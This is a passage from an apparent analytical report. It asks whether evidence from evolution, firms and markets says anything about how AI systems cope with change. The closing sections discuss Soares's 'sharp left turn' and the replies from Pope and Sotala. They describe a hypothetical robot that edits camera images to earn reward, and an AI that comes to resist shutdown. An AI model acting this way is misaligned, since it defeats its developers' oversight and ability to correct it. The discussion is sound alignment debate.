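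The best support for an evolved tendency to learn some fears more easily than others comes from monkeys. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka (1989) showed laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys edited videos in which another monkey seemed terrified of a toy snake, a toy crocodile, a flower or a toy rabbit. The viewers learned to fear the snake and the crocodile, but not the flower or the rabbit. Since they had never seen a real snake, experience can't explain the difference. In people, Kenneth Hugdahl and Ann-Christine Kärker (1981) paired pictures of snakes, spiders and electrical sockets with electric shocks. After the shocks stopped, the fear response lasted longer for snakes and spiders than for sockets. However, adults already know that sockets are safe in normal use, which could explain this result.

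Other experiments measure how fast people notice a danger. Arne Öhman, Anders Flykt and Francisco Esteves (2001), in *Emotion Drives Attention*, found that people picked out a snake or spider among flowers and mushrooms faster than a flower or mushroom among snakes and spiders. Isabelle Blanchette (2006), in *Snakes, Spiders, Guns, and Syringes*, added modern threats and found that people detected them at least as quickly as ancient ones. Elaine Fox, Laura Griggs and Elias Mouchlianitis (2007), in *The Detection of Fear-Relevant Stimuli*, found that people noticed guns about as fast as snakes.

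Learning probably explains why people spot guns quickly. *What's So Scary about Needles and Knives?* (LoBue, 2010) found that young children spotted syringes faster than pens but knives no faster than spoons, while adults spotted both syringes and knives faster than the harmless objects. Most of the children had had painful injections, but few had been hurt by a knife. Yet in earlier work by LoBue and Judy DeLoache, young children already spotted snakes faster than flowers or frogs. Evolution may therefore help people spot a few old dangers from an early age, and experience teaches them to spot new ones quickly too.

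This is good news for dangers that people already understand. But everyone who reacted quickly to a gun in the detection experiments had long known what guns do, so the experiments can't show how people respond to a new danger before anyone has told them it is dangerous.

### Longer lives and larger numbers

The strongest objection to a general claim of human mismatch is that people have done well in environments that nobody evolved for. The world's population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to over eight billion, and by common estimates average life expectancy has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73. *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan, 2007) put life expectancy at birth in groups with little access to medicine at 21 to 37 years, although many of those who survived childhood lived to about 70.

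Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, accept that humans have adapted to nearly every habitat on land over the last 100,000 years, including deserts, high mountains, rainforests and the Arctic. But they argue that industrial change may now be too fast for humans to adapt to. More than half of humanity lives in cities, and people in several rich countries spend about 93% of the day indoors. Longman and Shaw link pollution, noise and chronic stress to worse immunity, thinking and fertility, and suggest that these threaten people's ability to survive and reproduce.

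The claim that people are mismatched to modern conditions is hard to reconcile with the rise in life expectancy if it is a claim about survival. But birth rates in most rich countries are below replacement, though largely because people choose smaller families. The same population can therefore look badly mismatched when measured by number of offspring and very successful when measured by years of healthy life. Heart disease shows the opposite pattern, because it kills millions of people but has little effect on fitness, since they mostly die after having their children.

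Industrial cities harmed their inhabitants at first. Longman and Shaw note that crowding and poor sanitation helped cause cholera outbreaks in London in 1832 and 1854, and that sickness and death rates in the new cities rose until the early 20th century. Londoners adapted by building sewers rather than by evolving resistance to cholera. A body suited to small, scattered groups proved adequate in a city of millions once engineers had changed the city, but several decades passed and many people died before that happened.

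### Mismatch resistance

Egeland (2024), in *Mismatch Resistance and the Problem of Evolutionary Novelty*, argues that biologists need to explain success in new environments as much as failure. Selection can't prepare a species for conditions that none of its ancestors met, yet humans shop in supermarkets and have worked out the structure of DNA. He calls a trait mismatch resistant if it is relatively unlikely to become harmful as conditions move away from those in which it evolved. Resistance is a matter of degree and a judgement about the past, so a trait that has stayed useful through many changes may still fail in the next, although its record gives some reason to expect that it won't.

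Egeland's explanation relies on variability selection, an idea from the anthropologist Richard Potts. Selection favours quick, fixed responses in stable conditions, but if conditions keep changing, it can favour flexible traits that work in many of them. The immune system, for example, faces unpredictable parasites, so it produces a great variety of antibodies at random and multiplies the ones that work. Egeland thinks the unstable climate and landscape of East Africa may have favoured flexible thinking in a similar way.

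Many evolutionary psychologists have described the mind as a collection of specialised mechanisms, each for a problem that our ancestors faced repeatedly. One of them, Satoshi Kanazawa, concluded that the brain should struggle with anything unlike the African savanna. Egeland answers that the mind has both specialised and general mechanisms, because a fully general mind would be weak at everything and a fully specialised one would behave at random when its surroundings changed.

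The mechanism is plausible. Karve's experiment gives a simple case of it, in which bacteria that had lived with random changes became fitter in some conditions they had never met. But calling a trait mismatch resistant because it has stayed useful describes its record without explaining it. To test the explanation, researchers would need to measure how variable past conditions were, predict which traits should hold up, and then check. Egeland doesn't claim that any specific trait is mismatch resistant. The timing of his best examples is also a problem, because people had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone did science, so general intelligence can't be the whole reason for modern success.

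### Intelligence or accumulated culture

Steven Pinker, in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), argues that humans thrive in so many places because they can reason about cause and effect, cooperate, and use language to share what they learn. A hunter who understands how an animal moves can invent a trap for it within his lifetime. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich replied in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in the Arctic. People survive there by copying methods that many generations have improved, often without knowing why the methods work.

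The fate of European explorers in unfamiliar environments is often cited as evidence on whether competence carries over to new conditions. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha ate, but grew steadily weaker on it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha way of preparing it probably removed much of the danger. Burke and Wills died, but the Yandruwandha took King in, and he survived until a rescue party came.

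All 129 men on John Franklin's Arctic expedition died after ice trapped their two ships near King William Island in 1846, in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and left in good health. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Franklin's crew was far too large to live by hunting in an area with so little game, whereas Amundsen had only six companions.

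The experience of the Inuit in far northwest Greenland is harder to dismiss than cases involving Europeans. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older people, and the group lost the knowledge of how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors were as intelligent as their parents, remembered these tools and badly needed them. According to Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, they still went without them for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island taught them how to make them again.

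An experiment suggests how a method can improve without anyone understanding it. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, asked people to adjust weights on a wheel so that it rolled down a track faster. Each person saw the previous person's last settings. After five people, the wheels were much faster, but the later participants understood the physics no better than the first. This worked partly because a bad wheel did little harm and participants could easily see the result of each trial.

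Both sides accept that people need some intelligence and some culture, but they disagree about which usually limits adaptation. The answer affects how quickly people can adjust, because reasoning out a solution may take only days, whereas a tradition improves through repeated trials and copying. Accumulated culture is also selected, since people keep the methods that worked in past conditions, so it can become mismatched just as genes can. Burke and Wills could in principle have asked the Yandruwandha, but people can learn a solution from others only if someone has already found it.

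The Polynesians who settled New Zealand in about 1300 had no earlier inhabitants to learn from. Most of their tropical crops failed in the cooler climate, but they found ways to store sweet potatoes through the winter, and their descendants, the Māori, flourished. Their success is evidence for the power of reasoning, although they also brought many skills in sailing, fishing and farming. Other Polynesians settled Pitcairn and Henderson, two small, remote islands in the South Pacific, but had died out or left before Europeans arrived. Archaeologists know of these failures because the settlers left tools and hearths. Groups that failed within a season or two probably went unrecorded, like most failed invasions by other species.

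## Records of firms and investors whose markets changed

Businesses also copy methods without always knowing why they work. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that markets can still select successful conduct, because only profitable firms survive, whatever their managers thought they were doing. A firm needs only a better policy than its actual competitors have, not the best possible one.

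Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might credit them with foresight. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where people will still be travelling without knowing their reasons.

If the petrol moves to another road, travellers stranded on that road can set off again, and those on the old road run out. The pattern of travel adapts although no traveller has changed course, provided that the travellers are spread widely enough that someone is already on the right road. Such variety helps a market adapt, just as standing variation helps a population adapt.

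Imitation can reduce this variety. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever the successful ones had in common, such as customary mark-ups and accounting ratios. Copying makes sense when nobody can calculate the best policy, but it also leaves more firms with the same policies. Firms copy imperfectly, though, which restores some variety, and their mistakes are occasionally improvements.

Trial and error is also less useful when conditions change. A firm that tries a new policy and earns more can't easily tell whether the policy or the market was responsible. The economist Sidney Winter later added that if a firm succeeds without knowing why, its rivals may not know what to copy, and the firm itself may not keep doing what worked.

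A long record of success is weak evidence of skill unless you know how many firms started. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are tied again. By the standard formula, about 80 of the million pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about eight after a thousand years if their heirs took over. Alchian's figures are slightly higher. In each of those pairs, one player would have led the whole time by luck alone.

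### Illinois banks

Records that include the firms that failed make it easier to separate skill from luck. In 1996 William Barnett and Morten Hansen used such records to study banks in Illinois. State law there had long restricted branches, so most banks competed with others nearby. Barnett and Hansen proposed that a bank under pressure looks for improvements, which pushes its rivals to improve and puts the first bank under pressure again. They called this the Red Queen process, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

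If banks learn in this way, those that have faced more competition should be less likely to fail. To test such predictions, researchers estimate a failure rate, roughly the chance that a firm still in business will fail in the next year. Barnett and Pontikes (2008), in *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*, give a later version of the model:

r = r* × exp(aK + b_D T_D + b_R T_R).

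Here r* is the failure rate expected from factors such as the firm's size, its time in the market and the state of the economy. K is the number of different rivals the firm has ever faced. The two T terms measure the firm's past competition in rival-years, so one rival faced for one year adds one. A positive coefficient means that more of that kind of experience raises the failure rate, and a negative coefficient means that more of it lowers the rate.

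T_R measures recent competition and T_D measures distant competition. Each year of competition δ years ago adds 1/√δ to T_R and the remainder, 1 − 1/√δ, to T_D. A firm that faced 100 rivals in each of the last nine years has 900 rival-years, about 470 recent and 430 distant.

Barnett and Hansen found that recent experience of competition made the banks less likely to fail, while experience from the distant past made them more likely to fail. Facing many varied groups of rivals also made failure more likely, presumably because each group required a different adjustment. The banks seem to have learned lessons from competition that helped at first but later did harm.

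They explain the later harm as a competency trap, in which an organization's skill in an established way of working keeps it from adopting a better one. Suppose a bank handles ten loans a day with its old method. A new method would allow only six at first, but fifteen after a year's practice. If the bank compares the two after a month, it will keep the old one, and greater skill at the old method would make the new one look even worse by comparison.

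The harm from distant competition is better evidence than the benefit from recent competition that past lessons shaped the banks' behaviour. Weak banks tend to fail early, so banks with long histories of competition would be sturdier on average even if none had learned anything. These early failures could explain the benefit, but they don't explain why distant competition would do harm.

### Computer makers entering a new market

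Barnett and Pontikes asked what happens when a firm that has survived competition in one market enters another. They used records of 2,602 American makers of general-purpose computers up to 1994. Many of these firms made midrange machines, which were smaller than mainframes and sold mostly to organizations. Then microcomputers appeared, and the number of firms making them rose from three in 1975 to about 600 in 1990, before falling to about 300 in 1994.

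The first prediction was that competition in midrange computers would make a firm more likely to fail in microcomputers. The model represents this effect with the term dT_A, where T_A is the firm's rival-years in midrange computers and d is predicted to be positive. The second prediction was that midrange makers that had survived more competition, especially recently, would enter microcomputers at a higher rate. The estimates supported both predictions.

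Because the model is exponential, a moderate coefficient can imply a large effect for firms with long histories. If d were 0.3 per thousand rival-years (an invented figure), a firm with 1,000 rival-years in midrange computers would leave the microcomputer market at 1.35 times the usual rate. A firm with 3,484 rival-years, the longest midrange history in the data, would leave at 2.8 times the usual rate.

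Records that covered only surviving firms could bias such a study, so Barnett and Pontikes included every maker they could trace. To avoid a second source of bias, they counted a firm still operating at the end of the study as having lasted at least that long, instead of guessing when it would fail. They treated the 11 mergers between firms of similar size the same way.

The other problem is that survivors may simply be better firms. Better firms should also do better in microcomputers, so this would hide the effect on failure in the new market rather than create it, which makes the positive d more convincing. But survivors also chose whether to enter, and those that entered may have differed from those that stayed out. For example, a midrange maker whose main business was declining had more reason to enter.

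It is less clear that leaving the market meant failure. Of all market exits in the data, 93% were exits from the whole computer industry, but mainly because most firms made only one kind of computer. About 260 of the roughly 1,900 microcomputer makers also made midrange machines at some point. These firms could stop making microcomputers and continue their other business, which a newcomer couldn't do. The study also counted a firm as leaving if a much larger company bought it, though the sale may have been a good result for its owners.

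Some of the finer estimates are also sensitive to small changes in the data, because the variables are so closely correlated. Among microcomputer makers, recent competition had a correlation of 0.89 with distant competition and 0.98 with the number of different rivals. The estimate of d, which concerns experience in another market, may be less affected.

Barnett and Pontikes attribute the higher rate of entry to managers who overestimated their firms' ability to change because those firms had succeeded before. If they are right, the managers relied on a cue that had become misleading, as animals do in an evolutionary trap. Success in midrange computers was good evidence that a firm should keep making them, but poor evidence that it could make something else. However, the study did not measure what managers believed, and firms that survive hard competition may also have more money to spend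 on new ventures. In *The Red Queen among Organizations*, Barnett concludes more broadly that survivors are stronger only in the kind of market where they succeeded.

### Radio makers in television

The history of American television is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Klepper and Simons (2000), in *Dominance by birthright*, collected data on all American radio manufacturers and every firm that entered television production, including those that soon left. Radio makers with more experience were more likely to enter. Those that entered innovated more, survived longer and won larger market shares than newcomers, and they came to dominate the industry.

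As in the computer industry, experienced firms were more eager to enter the new market, but this time they were right to be. A high rate of entry by successful firms is therefore not by itself a sign of overconfidence.

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, offer a possible way to tell the cases apart. They distinguish a product's components from its architecture, meaning the way the components work together. An innovation can change the core idea behind a component, the links between components, or both:

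| | Links unchanged | Links changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Core ideas kept** | Incremental: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Architectural: a portable fan |
| **Core ideas replaced** | Modular: a digital telephone dial instead of an analogue one | Radical: central air conditioning |

A maker of ceiling fans that starts making portable fans already understands the blades and motor. But the motor now sits in the room, where people can hear it, and its size and weight affect the other parts in new ways. Henderson and Clark argue that established firms find this kind of change especially difficult because it seems to need only the expertise they already have, whereas a move to central air conditioning obviously calls for new expertise.

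The difficulty comes from how firms store knowledge. Early in an industry's history, engineers try many arrangements. Once most firms settle on one, they stop investing in the alternatives, much as some of Lenski's bacteria lost abilities they no longer used. Firms then organize their work around how the parts fit together. The blade and motor teams meet weekly because blades and motors affect each other, and each team learns which facts about the other's work it can ignore. If the links between the parts change, the teams may keep discussing issues that no longer matter and ignoring ones that now do.

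In the 1970s, one carmaker began to use a stronger, lighter steel. Its engineers designed a bonnet by their usual method, but in tests it shook with the vibration of the engine. The method had always worked with ordinary steel, although no one knew quite why.

Henderson and Clark tested their idea on makers of aligners, machines that position the patterns for printing circuits on silicon. They collected data on every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The industry went through four waves of architectural innovation, and a new entrant took the lead each time. In one wave, Canon introduced a machine that held the pattern slightly above the silicon instead of pressing the two together. Engineers at Kasper, an established firm, dismissed it as a copy of their own machine, although Canon had redesigned how the parts worked together.

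Henderson and Clark's study is good evidence of how architectural innovation hurts established firms, but poor evidence of how often it does. They chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of such harm.

The electronics company RCA adapted well to one new product and badly to another. It was a leading radio maker that became a leading television maker. But when its research centre built a prototype portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony used such radios to enter the American market, for years under licence from RCA, and RCA had great difficulty matching them. RCA therefore did better with television, even though the transistor radio looked more like its old product. Differences in general quality between firms can't explain this, because both cases involve the same firm.

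Television needed a picture tube and much new circuitry, so it was not a purely modular innovation. But radio makers could still use much of what they knew about receivers, mass production and selling to households through dealers. Microcomputers had familiar components, but many of their makers bought the processor and operating system from other companies and sold through shops, whereas makers of midrange computers were used to designing more of the system themselves and supporting customers directly. On this reading, experience helps if the new business still needs the same people to know the same things about each other's work.

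The reading fits, but someone who already knows which firms won could probably make it fit other cases too. A fair test would require classifying each innovation before the results were known. Henderson and Clark say the categories differ only by degree, which leaves plenty of room for judgement.

### Investors and August 2007

Investors often learn of their mistakes faster than manufacturers do. The efficient-market hypothesis holds that share prices already reflect the available information, so no simple strategy should beat the market for long without taking extra risk. Psychologists and behavioural economists have objected that investors make systematic errors. The economist Andrew Lo tried to reconcile the two views in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004).

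Lo argues that investors use rules of thumb learned by trial and error, and that losses gradually drive out people whose rules don't work. A market becomes efficient when many investors compete for few opportunities, and less efficient when conditions change and old rules stop working. Behaviour that looks irrational may therefore follow a rule that suited an earlier market. Lo found that the correlation between one month's American share returns and the next month's had risen and fallen since the 19th century, and that by this measure the market was more efficient at times in the 1950s than in the early 1990s. This fits his hypothesis, but so would many other patterns, because he doesn't specify in advance how quickly investors should adapt.

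In the week of 6 August 2007, several quantitative equity funds lost large sums. These funds used computer models to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against, aiming to make money whether the market rose or fell. The losses continued for days, so managers had time to make decisions, unlike in high-speed trading failures, which can be over in minutes.

The funds kept their positions secret, so Amir Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same kind in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). The strategy buys yesterday's losing shares and bets against yesterday's winners. Its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, probably in part because more investors were doing similar things. Funds could keep their profits up by borrowing more, but this also magnified their losses.

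From Tuesday to Thursday of that week, the simulated strategy lost 6.85%, and on Friday it gained 5.92%. Holding eight dollars of positions for each dollar of capital makes each day's return about four times as large. A fund with this leverage that kept its positions would have been down about 25% by Thursday evening and about 7% by Friday evening. A fund that sold on Thursday to limit its losses would have missed Friday's gain.

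Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. In their account, these sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds sold too. The evidence is indirect, but the quick rebound supports this explanation, since forced sales push prices away from their usual levels only temporarily.

If this is right, the models may still have identified cheap shares correctly, but more investors were now using similar models. Each fund could test its strategy on decades of prices, but those prices came from markets in which few investors traded that way. Past returns were a poor guide to the risk because the funds' own growth had changed the market.

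### The Lucas critique

Governments have a related problem when they use past data to predict the effects of a new policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern estimated under one policy can fail to hold under another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Inflation and unemployment are the usual example. Suppose workers agree their wages expecting 2% inflation. If inflation turns out to be 4%, labour is cheaper than planned and firms hire more. Say that unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. The records will show 4% unemployment in years with 4% inflation. A government might conclude that it can keep unemployment at 4% by holding inflation at 4%. But once workers expect 4% inflation, they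 ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to 5%.

In 1975 American inflation and unemployment were both above 8%, which surprised people who had relied on the old relationship between them. Oil prices had also risen sharply, so the 1970s were not a clean test of Lucas's argument. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the literature in 1995 and found little direct evidence that particular economic relationships had broken down for the reason Lucas gave. His argument shows that past regularities can fail, but finding out how often they do requires data.

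Lucas proposed basing predictions on things a policy doesn't alter, such as people's preferences and the available technology. This works better for a change in taxes or interest rates than for transformative AI, which would change the technology itself.

### What past changes left in place

All the changes described so far happened in economies that mostly stayed the same. When a maker of midrange computers failed in microcomputers, its customers could buy from someone else, its engineers could look for other jobs, and courts could settle its debts. The studies therefore show how firms cope when their market changes but almost everything around it still works.

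Barnett and Pontikes's statistical controls have the same limit. Over the decades they studied, American output grew to about two and a half times its starting level, and their model adjusts for this. But we can't tell from it how firms would fare if output grew that much in a few years, because no firm in the data experienced that.

The archives can help show where to look for trouble. If Henderson and Clark are right, an established firm may cope fairly well with AI that plainly requires new skills. It may be in more danger if it treats AI as a cheaper version of a familiar component, such as a faster clerk, when the system also changes which departments need to work together. Researchers could test this by recording how firms classify the change before it is known which firms succeed.

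The end of central planning in the Soviet bloc is perhaps the closest recorded case of a whole economy changing at once. Prices, owners, laws and customers all changed within a few years. By official figures, Russian output fell by about 40% between 1990 and 1998, though many of the factories and workers were still there. Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer, in *Disorganization* (1997), attribute part of the fall in former Soviet countries to the collapse of arrangements between factories and their specialised suppliers.

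Even then, the former communist countries could borrow from working market economies elsewhere, sell to them and copy their laws. If transformative AI disrupted every major economy at the same time, no unaffected major economy would be left to provide help or a model to copy.

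## Whether conclusions about evolution carry over to AI

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from organisms and firms. Applying it to AI means arguing by analogy, and researchers disagree about how much such an analogy can prove.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Carmakers that don't use landmines can learn nothing from the explosions. Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind an outcome in evolution, and AI development lacks that mechanism, we should leave evolution out of our forecasts. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor guide to detailed questions about AI but accepts it as an existence proof. For example, one counterexample from evolution, whatever its mechanism, is enough to refute the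 claim that a process which selects for a result always produces agents that want that result.

The example of beetles on beer bottles shows that skilled behaviour can misfire when a cue stops being reliable, but not how often a language model will misfire. We could estimate that from evolution only if selection and training worked in much the same way.

### How training differs from natural selection

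The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competing AI systems meet all three, and that selection will therefore make them selfish and power-seeking. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich answer in *The Selfish Machine* that a process can meet Lewontin's conditions and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, so they can make large changes at once, and they borrow improvements from unrelated systems. They can also select for obedience, as livestock breeders select for docility. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could evolve as Hendrycks fears.

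| | Natural selection | Training an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of inherited traits in a population | The weights of a single model |
| How each change arises | Random variation, then unequal survival | An algorithm calculates a direction for every weight |
| What counts as success | Leaving offspring in current surroundings | A score that developers choose |
| Foresight | None | Developers can predict a problem and change the data or the score |
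| Reruns | None | Developers can start again or return to a saved copy |

Training can also extract far more information per step than natural selection can. If one offspring in four survives to reproduce in an asexual population, selection provides at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information per generation. (Sexual reproduction can raise this limit by sorting many genes at once.) In pretraining, a language model predicts the next word of a text and then receives the real one. If the model gave the real word a probability of one in four, that word also provides 2 bits, but a single update may use a million words. The gap remains very large even though much of that information is noise or repetition.

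The gap is smaller in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A system that works on a task for hours and is then graded only pass or fail gets at most one bit of information from that grade.

The speed limits in the biological models therefore don't carry over to AI. Pagel and colleagues' limit, for instance, depends on mutation, inheritance and death. Developers who retrain a model on new data face other limits, such as the cost of computing and the supply of good examples. Retraining can fix a faulty model, but developers also have to notice the fault before it does irreversible harm.

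Pope also questions examples taken from modern people. Brains learn throughout life, and people living today learned how to behave in the modern world, not in the Stone Age. He therefore regards ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs on different data. A difference in their behaviour doesn't show what happens when a system that has already been trained meets new inputs.

This is a good objection to many comparisons between people and AI models, but it is weaker for the beetles. A male jewel beetle seems to learn little about what a female looks like, so a beetle encountering a bottle is fairly similar to a model with frozen weights processing unfamiliar data. A human may be the better comparison for an AI system that keeps learning during use.

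### Robustness to an unknown future

Foresight makes training faster than evolution, but it covers only problems that somebody has thought of. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that this leaves AI systems without robustness, an important part of general intelligence. Robustness here means the capacity to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations nobody could have foreseen.

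They build on the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. A roulette player faces risk, because the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. Under Knightian uncertainty, some of the possible outcomes are unknown. John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Lehman's team quote, give the invention of the wheel as an example. Nobody could have stated its probability beforehand, because describing the wheel would have meant inventing it.

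The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, as he thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. The difficulty is with events that nobody has conceived of. A planner can reserve a 5% probability for "something else", but that doesn't tell her what to prepare for.

Reinforcement learning usually leaves no room for such events. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, fixed probabilities that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward r for each step. The system looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

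r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 0.00004 of an immediate one. Lehman and colleagues call the assumptions behind this a closed world. The formalism takes for granted that the system will operate in the world it trained in and that this world won't change. It also ignores consequences that lie far enough ahead.

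More training can then make a system more fragile, because the system learns to rely on whatever was always true in the closed world. Suppose every traffic light in the training data stands at a junction. Nothing in that data would teach a driving system to tell a working light from one lying in the back of a trailer. Lehman and colleagues say such lights have confused self-driving cars. They see the same error in the mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders relied on models in which large numbers of risky loans would not default together. If ten loans each have a 10% chance of default, the chance that all ten default is one in ten billion when the defaults are independent, but one in ten when a single cause, such as falling house prices, decides them all.

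Lehman's team call the usual machine-learning approach "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect problems, add others they expect to arise, train one policy on all of them and release it into a changing world. Evolution instead works by "diversify-and-filter". It keeps producing different organisms, each in effect a bet on what the future will be like, and later events eliminate the wrong bets. Organisms are also part of each other's surroundings, so every adaptation creates new problems for others.

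This account depends on the order of events. A surviving lineage has repeatedly coped with problems that arose after its traits did, which is a harder test than doing well on a fixed set of old problems. A training run that mixes old and new data omits this test, because the model never has to face later problems after training only on earlier ones.

Lehman and colleagues' main evidence for evolution's success is that its products can thrive in places where they did not evolve. They mention zebra mussels in the Great Lakes, but this example, like other famous invaders, comes from a record that leaves out most failures. They also say that American drivers can manage on British roads, whereas a self-driving system trained only in the United States probably couldn't. However, an American driver knows before she lands that the British drive on the left, and she has decades of other experience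 to help her, so the comparison tests breadth of knowledge more than robustness to the unknown.

Survivorship is a more serious problem. By common estimates, more than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct. Evolution has kept life going for billions of years mostly by replacing species that failed. Lehman and colleagues openly include elimination as half of their mechanism, but an AI industry that worked the same way would stay competent by discarding most of its systems, which is acceptable only if each failure does limited harm.

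Their argument also depends on survivors being sturdier than other lineages, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose half of all lineages have a 90% chance of surviving each upheaval and the rest have a 50% chance. After five upheavals, about 31% of the lineages remain, and 95% of those belong to the sturdier half. A survivor's chance of surviving a sixth upheaval is then 88%, compared with 70% for a lineage picked at random at the start. But if every lineage had a 70% chance each time, the survivors were lucky and their chance is still 70%.

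The fossil record gives mixed support. Leigh Van Valen's *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973) found that within a group of related organisms, old genera and families were about as likely to die out as young ones. Later studies have found exceptions, but if Van Valen was roughly right, a lineage's long survival is weak evidence of how it will do next, perhaps because its rivals keep improving too.

In January 2025, Lehman's team thought it optimistic to expect larger networks to become robust simply by generalizing better. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and newer ones have scored far higher than older ones on ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks made up of unfamiliar puzzles. This counts against any claim that AI systems can handle only familiar kinds of task.

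The high scores are weaker evidence against the claim about unforeseeable situations, because they came from newer models, whose developers knew that such puzzles existed. They show most clearly that the industry can respond to a problem that someone has written down. The industry also diversifies and filters to some extent, since companies try different designs and drop the ones that do badly. To learn whether a single model is robust in Lehman's sense, researchers would have to freeze it and test it on problems that arose only after its release.

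### Competence that outlasts its purpose

Lehman and colleagues worry that AI systems will lose their competence in unfamiliar conditions. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, instead expects them to stay competent but lose their alignment, meaning their tendency to pursue the aims their developers intended. He predicts a "sharp left turn", a stage at which AI systems begin to work very well in fields far from their training, but their alignment does not generalize as far as their capabilities.

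Soares expects skill to carry over because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). False beliefs lead to predictions that turn out wrong, and training then adjusts whatever produced them. But training doesn't correct a wrong aim as long as it leads to the right behaviour in training.

Suppose developers reward a cleaning robot whenever a camera shows a tidy room. A robot whose goal is tidy rooms will earn the same score as one whose goal is tidy pictures. If the robots later learn to edit the pictures, both will still be competent, but only the first will keep cleaning. Researchers have produced small failures of this kind in trained models. Soares describes a larger, hypothetical one, in which a company trains an AI to let certain characters in video games shut it down. The training seems to work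 until the AI becomes capable enough to recognize that being shut down would interfere with its other goals.

The central analogy is to evolution. Selection favoured ancestors whose desire for sex led to children, but it couldn't give them a desire to spread their genes, because they didn't know what genes were. Modern people do know, and many use contraception anyway. In another post, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Hardly anyone would, so people evidently don't want what evolution selected for.

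Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly with examples about food. People evolved a taste for sweetness when sweet foods supplied energy, then used their intelligence to invent sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy.

This argument is attractive because it explains why good behaviour in tests might not last, but it is hard to check for the same reason. Soares says that a model's ability to answer moral questions well is little evidence either way, and he admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He also concedes that human developers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee the problem and change the training, though he finds current proposals for doing so unpromising.

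### Replies to the contraception argument

Pope thinks human ability leapt for a reason that doesn't apply to AI development. Even at two updates per second, a brain would make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, almost everything a person learned was lost when they died. Once people could pass some of it on, progress no longer depended on genetic change. If only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI companies already use most of their computing for the main training run, so Pope sees no comparable unused capacity that could produce a similar leap.

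He doesn't rule out very fast progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or collect their own training data. But he expects developers to be able to experiment with both as they go. He lists eight techniques for making models behave as intended and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that none of the advances would make any of the techniques useless. All 88 combinations can be tested, which is a merit of the prediction, but he didn't test them.

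Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, disputes that evolution was selecting for genetic fitness. Selection favoured dark peppered moths in polluted English cities, then light ones again when the air became cleaner. Sotala imagines a breeder who selects for lighter moths. In his example, the light gene variant has a fitness of 45, meaning that it leaves 45 copies for each one in the parents' generation, and the dark variant has a fitness of 32.5. The breeder is selecting for light moths rather than for fitness, which only measures how strongly he favours the light variant.

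On this view, evolution selected people for particular desires, including the desires to have sex, have children and look after them, and people still have them. Sotala adds that contraception is a poor example of a break with the past, because people limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before it. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers. He concludes that an AI that developers trained steadily towards one target should be more likely than humans were to keep to its target.

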